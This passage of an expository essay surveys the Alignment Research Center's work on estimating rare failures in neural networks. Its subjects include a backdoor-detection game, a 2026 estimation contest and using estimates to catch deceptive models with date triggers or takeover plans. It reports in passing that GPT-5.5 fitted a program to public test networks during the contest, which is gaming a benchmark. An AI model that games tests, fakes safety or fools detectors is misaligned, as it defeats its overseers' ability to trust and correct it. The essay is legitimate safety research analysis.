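For example, one program might ignore its input $x$ and output 0, while another calculates $x(x+1)$ and outputs the remainder after division by two. The second program also always outputs 0, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Once an obfuscator has scrambled both programs, no efficient algorithm can recover that reason from the second, because such an algorithm could also tell the two programs apart. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues,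 2024) notes that cryptographers constructed an efficient obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

An obfuscated program still has a short explanation, which consists of the original program and the random numbers the obfuscator used. Obfuscation therefore doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle, but it shows that an explanation can be practically impossible to find from the obfuscated program alone.

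### A game about backdoors

Christiano and colleagues studied what this means for detecting backdoors. They define a game in four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from some family of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger, $x^*$, from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function from the family, $f^*$, which disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
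4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who chose it could take any two functions that nearly agree and present either one as the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. The defender can win almost every time only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

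The winning strategy is to train a new function on random examples of the suspect function's answers, repeat this many times, and take a vote on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender reports a backdoor. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and $f^*$ differs from $f$ on one input in a million. The defender trains each new function on about 200,000 answers, and there is at least an 80% chance that these include no altered inputs. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

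A defender with limited time can use the same strategy on any family that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for general logic circuits. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random, flips its output only on the trigger, and scrambles the result. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than chance. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so this rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network.

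Decision trees, by contrast, are easy to defend. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input's bits until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Only one random input in a billion reaches any particular leaf 30 questions deep. An attacker who wants to change the answer on the trigger but on few other inputs almost always needs the trigger to end at a deep leaf. In an ordinary tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million goes that deep. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once and is much faster than learning it. Christiano and colleagues left open whether shallow circuits are also easy to defend.

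The game is only a rough model of a network that turns against its developers, because such a network would not act on a random trigger and retraining a copy might reproduce the problem. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuit. But it argues that trained networks are already obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers can barely interpret them.

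The same post suggests a way around the impossibility result. The attacker builds the scrambled circuit with a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the backdoor. Developers who watch all of training, instead of only inspecting the result, may be in a similar position to a defender with the key.

### Recording structure as it forms

ARC's Mike Winer describes a plan to build the explanation during training, adding to it whenever the model learns something. The model might learn a fact about the world, such as that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys ozone, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in the board game Go. Winer thinks that extracting all of this from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but that extracting it during training is probably possible. This plan is why the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling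 principle gives the explaining algorithm the training seed.

ARC expects this record to be a form of compression, so it draws on measures of how far a string can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a thousand zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a thousand coin flips has about 1,000 bits.

Anything with a surprising property has a shorter description than usual. If only one in $2^{100}$ strings of 1,000 bits has some property, we can describe a string that has it by giving its position in a list of all such strings. This takes 900 bits plus a description of the property. Such a description isn't useful, because finding the string it describes means searching through $2^{1000}$ candidates.

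Complexity also fails to distinguish structure from noise. A thousand coin flips have about the highest complexity possible, although "it's random" describes everything important about them. Sophistication is meant to measure only the structure. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set capturing the string's structure, so that the string looks like a random member of the set.

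For example, the string 110011110000 consists of six random bits, each written twice. The relevant set is "all strings made of doubled bits", and picking out this string takes six more bits. A 1,000-bit string made the same way has a complexity of about 500 bits, but its sophistication is very low because the set is just as easy to describe. A string of zeros and a string of coin flips also have low sophistication.

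An estimator could use a description of the set as advice. Suppose we want to know how often neighbouring bits agree in the 1,000-bit string. If we presume the bits are independent, we get 50%. If we know that the bits come in doubled pairs, we can deduce that neighbours within a pair always agree and that neighbours from different pairs agree half the time, which gives 75% without looking at any of the bits. ARC's hope of treating a trained network as a random instance of a more complex architecture depends on finding a description like this.

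Running time also matters here. Winer proposes a series of progressively longer but faster programs for the game-playing network AlphaZero. In these terms, they would be descriptions of the network's structure under increasingly strict time limits. He has noticed that when ARC's estimators fail, some time-limited measure of complexity or sophistication usually seems relevant. He also suspects that watching a network form is connected to having a short program that would recreate it, but says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

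A practical drawback of watching training is that ARC has to be there from the start. Matolcsi imagines a company that keeps adapting a base model it trained years earlier. ARC would have missed the original training, so it might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch. Training also begins with predicting ordinary text, long before the model acquires the behaviour that developers worry about, so the explanation would have to be general enough to adapt to that behaviour later.

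### What the search should explain

Matolcsi's main objection would apply even if ARC could observe everything. In 2025, ARC planned to search for explanations by minimising a loss that measured their quality, using some percentage of the training compute. Matolcsi argued that a large network contains far more to explain than this compute could cover, and saw no way to direct the search to the parts that matter for safety.

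Some of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, so a search for explanations should take this prediction as given. But if the search also takes as given that the model behaves well when asked to, the resulting explanation won't show why the model behaves well.

A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned any theory that connects them. If the loss rewards deeper explanations, the search for explanations could use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, and there is no limit to how much compute this kind of work could take. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only has to capture what the model has learned. Matolcsi doubts that this means anything for a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

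ARC also considered working backwards from a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector to explain only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. According to Matolcsi, nobody had a plan for tracing the output back to those parts.

One supporter of ARC's approach replied that gradient descent already solves this problem. A language model has too few weights to memorise every fact, but it learns to memorise who Barack Obama is and to apply a general rule to falling fruit, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise. Training explanations with a suitable loss might separate facts in the same way. Deception would then be explained rather than taken as a given, because a deceptive model has internal reasons for what it does.

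Matolcsi was not persuaded, arguing that gradient descent makes those choices because they improve the model's predictions. If a model with a hidden motive performs just as well as an honest one, explaining the motive neither helps to explain the performance nor makes the explanation simpler. The search would have to explain the motive reliably while ignoring many other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. This seems to be Matolcsi's strongest point, because the safety case depends on explaining details like the motive.

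In 2025, an ARC researcher conceded part of the criticism. The researcher had hoped to leave facts about the world until later, but came to agree that no realistic application could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about is trained on real data. ARC still thought it would be easier to first work out what explanations are. Matolcsi gave the full agenda roughly no chance of success, and reported that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%.

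### ARC's answers in 2026

In a later comment, ARC says its answers to most of these questions are now much clearer, though perhaps no more comforting. The biggest change is that ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. It used to expect to take some logical facts as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now says an estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than playing a series of games would.

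ARC no longer wants a separate explanation for each behaviour that someone considers important, so it doesn't need to divide a budget among them. It wants one explanation of the whole model, about as long as the weights and built up during training. The explanation leaves out unimportant details, which the estimator handles by doing more calculation. A very specific question may need extra advice, about as long as the question itself.

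ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to record. It plans to learn them by prediction, as the model does, and to prefer simple facts from which the model's behaviour follows. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple because it takes few weights to store, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself and so would be a very poor assumption to start from. ARC thinks there will always be simpler facts to start from when a model has its own mechanisms for planning and memory.

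If this works, it answers the objection about hidden motives, because an explanation of the whole computation has to account for any motive in it, even if the search doesn't recognise the motive as important. But ARC now has a different hard problem, which is to explain all the learned structure in a network instead of selected parts, still with about as much compute as training. ARC says the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to the earlier steps. They also make failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer excuse a bad estimate in a purely computational setting by calling the behaviour a fact about the world. Matolcsi welcomed the update but felt too far removed from the work by then to assess it.

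### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Small networks that do purely computational tasks are a good place to test this, because nothing about the outside world needs explaining. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. They come in four families, one for each task. ARC has spent the longest on networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. Each network reads one number at a time and updates its hidden neurons $h$ by the rule

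$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\big).$$

After the last number, another matrix turns $h$ into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. ARC tried to estimate the accuracy of three of these networks from their weights:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Explained; the estimate is far cheaper than sampling |
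| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained; the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not explained; no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest network has two hidden neurons. ARC built an ideal version of it by hand, with weights of $1$ and $-1$. If the input is 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are then 2 and $-2$, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the network calculates the difference between the two numbers, and the scores depend on the sign of that difference.

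The trained network does almost the same thing. Its scores follow a different linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers with slightly unequal weights, which differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. It therefore makes mistakes when the numbers are nearly equal, and the geometry gives an error rate of about

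$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Under surprise accounting, the explanation costs about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, which is its standard for full understanding.

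Checking regions one at a time won't work for larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC also built by hand an improved version of the network that is 99.99% accurate.

The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, apart from the latest. Another measures how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others calculate the maximum with one number left out, which is useful for this task. For the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest of these is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

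But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and the errors in its approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex. A good account of five neurons did not produce an estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has made it an open challenge. To rule out lucky guesses, a method must work on average over many noisy copies of the network. Several readers have since described more of the circuit. ARC told one of them that the remaining step was to deduce the correlations between neurons from the weights instead of observing them.

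Training a network of this size takes very little compute, yet several researchers have tried and failed to explain this one. This counts against the bet, but less than it might seem to, because ARC analysed the finished weights by hand, whereas the bet concerns an automated search during training. ARC regards the hand analysis as a warm-up. Five months after the collection's release, Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example, presumably not counting the two smaller networks. A fairer test would be whether an algorithm could follow the 432-weight network through training and produce an explanation good enough to match sampling, but ARC has not reported such an algorithm.

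## Do results on simple networks carry over to deep and trained ones?

ARC can predict the average output of a wide random network with hundreds of thousands of weights, but not the accuracy of a trained network with only 432 weights. ARC hopes to perfect its methods on random networks first and then adapt them at each step of training. A trained network presumably keeps much of the randomness it started with, so a method that fails on random networks is unlikely to work on trained ones. Random networks are still a problem too, because cumulant propagation does worse than sampling once a network of width 256 has eight hidden layers.

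### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods for deep random networks. AIcrowd asked for programs that read a ReLU network's weights and return every neuron's average activation over Gaussian inputs, though only the last layer counted towards the score. The organisers got their reference values by running each network about a billion times.

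Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but had a fixed budget of floating-point operations for each network. A library called flopscope counted the operations. At first contestants could also run other code, and the organisers converted its running time into operations at an unfavourable rate. In Phase 2 all computation had to go through the counter. A program that exceeded its budget on a network got the score for answering zero. Otherwise its score was

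$$\text{MSE} \times \max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of operations it used and $B$ is the budget. Lower is better. A plain sampler gains nothing by using more of its budget once it has used a tenth, since twice as many runs halve the error and double the cost.

Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge made the networks four times deeper (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), and Phase 2 made them wider and shallower (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). Phase 2 closed on 17 October.

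| Round | Width | Layers | Budget per network | Runs this would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | about 65,500 |

The last column is calculated from the number of operations in one run, roughly $2n^2L$ for a network of width $n$ with $L$ layers. The column's values hardly change, so contestants always had to beat sampling with about the same number of samples.

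### Sampling wins at 32 layers

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but according to AIcrowd, the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. This shows that sampling is easier to make work at this depth. ARC could still be right, since contestants may not have found the best possible algorithm.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), gives the most detailed account and covers the methods that contestants chose to publish. Many of the best methods replaced random inputs with a carefully arranged set. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. Several teams used a Kerdock design, which combines 129 coordinate systems in 256 dimensions. Any two axes from different systems meet at the same angle, about 86°. Taking both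 directions along every axis gives $129 \times 256 \times 2 = 66{,}048$ inputs.

Team Puffi measured 2.36 times as much squared error with independent random inputs as with a nearly complete version of this design. Another participant, kaileh57, proved that no fixed set of this many inputs, each with a non-negative weight, could improve on the full design by more than 0.0233%. The proof uses the infinite-width approximation of a 32-layer network.

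Contestants also saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never fire, although one found that skipping too many doubled the error. Some of the best entries combined sampling with analytic formulas. Team Puffi used a formula for the first nine layers to correct the sampled averages, which reduced the error by 17.6% in its tests.

The table compares some Phase 1 scores, in units of $10^{-8}$. The two rows marked "test" are experiments that used information that was unavailable to contestants.

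| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's entry without sampling | 165 |
| Plain sampling | 65 |
| Team Puffi's entry with a Kerdock design | 9.1 |
| Test: formula with the true means and covariances | 5.5 |
| Leading entry at the end of the phase | 1.8 |
| Test: also with each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis | 0.8 |

### How good could a formula be?

In the first test in the table, the participant trim_qewas took a formula that passes means and covariances from layer to layer and replaced both with their true values at every layer. With those values, the formula would have placed about fifth. jamesrahenry concluded that analytic formulas lose Phase 1, however well people implement them.

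That conclusion seems too strong. The ranking apparently dates from before the organisers removed two extreme scores, and adding the true skewness and kurtosis gives a better score than the top remaining entry. Also, putting true values into one part of a method doesn't always give an upper limit on its accuracy. When trim_qewas corrected only the variances, the estimate became 8.5 times worse, because the formula's errors had been partly cancelling each other out.

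In practice, such statistics are hard to compute accurately through 32 layers. Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks* describes Team Puffi's attempt, which keeps ARC's third-order method but approximates the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns in how the covariances respond to changes. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method and by 48% compared with its fourth-order method, using about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute.

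The error also grew more slowly with depth. Doubling the depth multiplied it by about 4.6, compared with 6.5 for ARC's third-order method and 17.5 for its fourth-order method. The error was still about eight times that of a Kerdock design on the same networks. The remaining error may have usable structure. In trim_qewas's analysis of a related formula, 68% of the final error lay in six directions, which a program can calculate from the weights.

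jamesrahenry also measured where formulas start losing to sampling. At width 256 and depth 32, a basic formula and plain sampling were almost equally accurate, with an error ratio of 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. In networks of width 64 the formula fell behind before layer 24, and in networks of width 1,024 it kept up until at least layer 48.

This near parity is consistent with sampling's win in the contest. The comparison gave both methods the same amount of computation, enough for only 512 runs at width 256, while the contest allowed about 65,000. More runs make sampling more accurate, but extra computation doesn't improve a basic formula.

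### Removed scores and research run by AI

For much of Phase 1, the two best scores on the public leaderboard, 0.0095 and 0.15 in the table's units, were far better than any published method could explain. The organisers removed both in the final recalculation, and one of the contestants reappeared in the middle of the board. jamesrahenry notes that this administrative decision left the scores without a technical explanation.

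Scores could be misleading in other ways. One contestant discovered that flopscope didn't count the additions in certain large operations, which roughly doubled the budget, then reported the bug and disclaimed the score. Contestants could also tailor their programs to the 50 networks used for the public score. *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, by marius_binner, pointed to an entry that used the same number of operations on each of the 50 private networks but different numbers on different public ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

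The entry that took over first place had about one-fifth the raw error of the best Kerdock designs, and its method was unpublished. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only fixed sets with non-negative weights. A method could do better by using negative weights, adapting the set to each network or combining sampling with a formula. Another contestant, andrei_bulzan, weighted the 129 coordinate systems differently for each network, using the true answers to choose the weights. This reduced the error about 5.5-fold, but the best rule that didn't use the answers reduced it by only about 1%.

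Almost everyone who published a method relied heavily on AI. The writer of an 82-page report did not edit a line of code in the usual way during the whole contest. Another contestant found, when a second model checked the work, that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test networks. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper trained a neural network to do the estimating, using about half a million random networks as examples. Its central mechanism used 61% of the computation but had almost no effect on the answers.

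The Alignment Research Center wanted to find out how much AI could achieve when given a clear score to improve, but wasn't sure that anyone would learn general lessons from the winning code. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) therefore offer a separate prize for ideas that improve understanding. The guidelines favour mechanistic methods over sampling and finely tuned constants, and ask contestants to label any AI-generated explanation they haven't checked.

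### Wider networks favour formulas

AIcrowd openly chose the Phase 2 networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. ARC's researchers had conjectured that the relative error of their method is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $K$ is roughly the highest cumulant order it tracks. Going from 256 × 32 to 1,024 × 16 reduces $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, so for $K = 3$ this bound falls by a factor of $8^3 = 512$. The contestants' figures imply that the third-order method's error fell roughly 270-fold, from about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$. This is a rough comparison across different sets of networks, but it fits the conjecture fairly well.

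At this size, ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes how a one-person team brought it within the budget, with Claude writing all the code. Some savings came from rearranging the calculation without changing the result. Others came from compressing the third-order cumulants that arise in early layers, since these become simpler as they pass through the network. 504aldo also approximated part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer, which took almost no computation and halved the error.

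By September this entry had a score of $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$, compared with about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ for plain sampling, and ranked around tenth. 504aldo describes this as a 200-fold advantage for analytic methods. The advantage over well-designed sampling is probably smaller. It would be about 30-fold if the best published sampling methods from Phase 1 beat plain sampling about sevenfold here, as they did in that phase.

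Mechanistic methods were far ahead at the wider shape in September. The leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used about 15% of the budget, so they were very probably analytic too, though 504aldo didn't know how they worked. The final ranking depends on a new set of networks, so the September leaderboard doesn't show who won.

The wider shape also makes the task easier for formulas, so this success doesn't solve the problem of depth at a fixed width. No one fully understands why 504aldo's shortcut works, either. The multipliers came from fitting eight public networks. Another contestant tested a similar relationship and found that it was nearly exact in the first layer but almost absent by layer 15. 504aldo replied that the two had measured different quantities.

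### When the second layer has been trained

Training causes a different problem from depth, and that problem can appear even in a very shallow network. ARC says it made progress in 2025 towards matching sampling on trained two-layer MLPs, among other settings. The simplest case keeps the first layer random and trains only the second.

Suppose that there are enough random neurons in the first layer, with biases, for a neuron in the second layer to learn the product of two inputs, $Z = x_1x_2$. If both inputs come from a standard bell curve, $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The true average of its ReLU is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$. Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian approximation and adds corrections of higher order:

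| Highest order of correction | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.299 |
| 6 | 0.499 |
| 8 | −0.436 |

The fourth-order correction helps, but the later ones make the estimate worse, and the last estimate is negative, which is impossible for a ReLU. Extra width would not help, because the fourth cumulant of $x_1x_2$ is 6 no matter how many neurons compute it. With random second-layer weights, the fourth cumulant would shrink as the network became wider, but training has set these weights for their combined effect.

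Wu and colleagues have suggested splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part. In this example, an explanation could simply state that the neuron multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. Once $x_1$ is fixed, $Z$ is exactly Gaussian with standard deviation $|x_1|$, so the average of its ReLU is $0.399\,|x_1|$. Averaging over $x_1$ gives

$$0.399 \times 0.798 \approx 0.318,$$

which is the right answer. If the neuron's random weights also add independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, the only change is that the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{x_1^2 + s^2}$. The estimator treats the structure exactly and approximates only the noise.

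Doing this for a whole network is much harder, because someone has to find the structured part, and there may be too much of it to treat exactly. Dividing each structured direction into 10 intervals gives 1,000 cases for three directions but 10 billion for ten. The remaining weights also may not behave randomly, because training adjusted them together with the structured ones. These difficulties may be why a method that works on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights has not yet helped with the 432-weight network.

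ARC has a few results that hold for any weights. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports one for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators. That result covers trained chains as well as random ones, but not networks with nonlinear functions between the layers.

The result is part of an attempt to prove that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. The measure of success is the cumulative squared error, which roughly means the total of the squared errors as the budget grows. For sampling, this total is proportional to

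$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots,$$

which is infinite. A mechanistic estimator with a finite total would be better by a logarithmic factor. Hilton and colleagues found such estimators for several problems, including random logic formulas, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The matching sampling principle itself could still be true. But any large advantage on trained networks will have to come from their particular structure, since it can't follow from a general theorem about all computations.

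### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC tried a problem closer to practice before it turned to random networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They drew each input token independently from a known distribution and estimated how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one.

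They measured token probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. An output with a probability of one in a million has only about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in that many random runs.

One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the search by counting each success as $P(x)/Q(x)$. Here $P(x)$ is the true probability of an input and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the search picks it. For example, if the output occurs only when the first token is "def", which happens once in 1,000 inputs, the search could pick "def" half the time and count each success as 0.002. One method used gradients to decide which tokens to favour at each position. The other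 took a random walk through possible inputs, moving towards those that gave the target token a higher score.

The other methods extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. One fitted a Gaussian to the model's final scores. Another split each final activation into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, and treated the two as independent. It could then combine any component with any remainder, which turned 65,536 observed activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

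Both groups of methods beat naive sampling, but those that searched for inputs did better than those that used activations. For these models and outputs, presuming independence was less useful than finding examples. The activation methods were not mechanistic in ARC's later sense, because they fitted a distribution to sampled activations instead of deducing one from the weights, so their weaker results are only indirect evidence about ARC's current approach.

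Search needs some sign that it is getting closer to the rare output, a weakness that these tests probably didn't expose. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular random password of 20 letters, almost every guess looks equally bad, and there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ passwords to try. A method based on activations doesn't need to find the password, but it could still fail if the model's ordinary activations contain no information about what the password does.

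### Inputs known only from examples

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the exact input distribution, whereas developers have only records of past requests. ARC plans to give its estimator a description of the relevant input distribution, and an error in this description can be serious even if the estimator is perfect.

Suppose a model fails whenever some property of the input exceeds 5, and a developer has measured this property in 10,000 past inputs. The measurements look like a standard Gaussian, so the developer fits a Gaussian and calculates that the property exceeds 5 about three times in 10 million. If the distribution really is Gaussian, this estimate will typically be within about 20% of the truth, even though none of the 10,000 inputs came close to causing a failure.

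Now suppose that one input in 100,000 comes from a different group of users, for whom the property has a standard deviation of 5. There is a 90% chance that the developer's records contain no one from this group. But 16% of the group's inputs cause a failure, so the true failure rate is more than six times the estimate. No analysis of the model's weights could reveal this error, because it lies in the developer's assumptions about the users.

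One way to describe realistic inputs is to use a second AI model to generate them and treat that model as part of the network, as the matching sampling principle allows. However, the generator is also a trained network, so the estimator would have to handle its structure too. The generator has also learned from a limited set of examples, and it is likely to be least accurate about the rare inputs that matter most. If it produces a dangerous kind of request 100 times less often than real users do, an estimate of how often those requests cause failures will be 100 times too low for real users, even if it is exact for the generator's inputs.

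## Would such explanations make an AI system safe?

Suppose ARC succeeds and a program can explain a trained network well enough to outperform sampling. The explanation would be about as long as the network's weights, and nobody could read it. Developers could use it only to answer questions they can state precisely.

ARC needs good questions as well as good explanations. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano discusses a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The estimator would never report that the program isn't trying, but anyone who asked for the program's chance of winning that game would get a lower number. Similarly, he expects that if developers ask how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong, the estimate "will spike" when a model starts trying to take over.

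### The plan from start to finish

Winer set out the whole plan on ARC's blog in June 2026. While a network trains, another program records the structure the network acquires and turns it into advice for an estimator. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs the network will receive and calculates the probability of a catastrophe, such as a coup or the sabotage of a newer model's training. Developers then train the network to lower that probability. For economic reasons, they would probably still release the network itself rather than a system built from the explanation.

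Winer lists five ingredients, which are at very different stages:

- Estimators that deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights. ARC has these for wide random networks and some other simple cases.
- Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into advice. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a non-trivial example.
- A way to handle real inputs, which developers know only from examples. ARC has spent little time on this, but now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions.
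- Something to align to, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world.
- Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Winer considers optional.

His simplest case of real inputs is a quantity that follows a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, and a developer wants to know how often the quantity exceeds 3. The developer could count the examples above 3, or estimate the mean from all the examples and calculate the frequency from that. If the true mean is 0, the second method has a mean squared error about 69 times smaller for the same number of examples.

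### A failure that training never meets

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) basic scheme pairs a catastrophe detector with adversarial training, in which an attacker looks for inputs that make catastrophes likely and the model learns to avoid those catastrophes. ARC imagines building the detector from many copies of an existing language model, which would investigate each output carefully. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes that this would be too expensive to do for every output after release, so the detector has to be used during training. The scheme could fail if catastrophes are too rare to sample or if the model learns to fool the detector.

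Rare failures matter when a model has many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. A rare failure can also become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

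Suppose such a model adds up clues about the date. On today's inputs the total, $Z$, follows a standard bell curve, and the model does something harmful when $wZ > 6$, where $w$ is one of its weights. If $w = 1$, the risk is

$$P(wZ > 6) = P(Z > 6/w) \approx 10^{-9}.$$

A developer who trains on 10 million inputs has a 99% chance of never seeing the failure, in which case training does nothing to prevent it. An estimator built on an explanation of how the model uses the clues can calculate the risk from this formula, and differentiating the formula shows that reducing $w$ lowers the risk. Reducing $w$ to 0.9 cuts the risk about 75-fold, even if no one has seen a failure.

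But the model could still be dangerous in 2032. If the clues then add up to 12, a model with $w = 0.9$ gets 10.8, well above 6. To make it safe, training has to reduce $w$ to 0.5, where the estimated risk on today's inputs is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$. A probability that small has practically no effect on an ordinary loss. Developers could penalise the logarithm of the estimate instead, but the estimator would have to be accurate at probabilities far smaller than any that ARC's methods have handled, even on random networks.

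The attacker can help by finding a source of inputs for which the clues average 3. If it does, the original model fails on about one in 740 of those inputs, and the failure will show up in ordinary training. With a good estimator, the failures could be rarer, as long as they were common enough for the estimate to affect training.

The estimate may not have to be very accurate either. The Alignment Research Center describes a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If 1 in 100 actions is extreme in any given direction by chance, and the directions are independent, an action is extreme in all 20 with probability $10^{-40}$. A model only pretending to be safe would cause catastrophes far more often, because it would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it did so with probability $10^{-12}$, an estimate wrong by a factor of a million could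 still distinguish it from a harmless model.

### Which inputs to use

Matolcsi doubts that this would work and explains why in a series of posts that Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends. One problem is how to describe realistic inputs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sample prompts. All three occur together with probability $8 \times 10^{-12}$ if they are independent, but 2 in 10,000 if they always coincide, and it may be impossible to tell from the weights which is true.

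ARC answered that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, a good explanation will include this. Matolcsi thinks this position is reasonable but means giving up on ordinary failures, because a model probably has no information about how often a strange prompt will make it misbehave. The aim could instead be to extract the probability that a scheming model assigns to having an opportunity to strike, but Matolcsi sees little difference between this and the older problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

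Developers could stop requiring realistic inputs and use the estimate only as a quantity to minimize in training. The attacker would then have to describe a complicated source of inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to name a single input that makes it misbehave, which Matolcsi expects to be very hard. Training could also lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, without reducing the danger.

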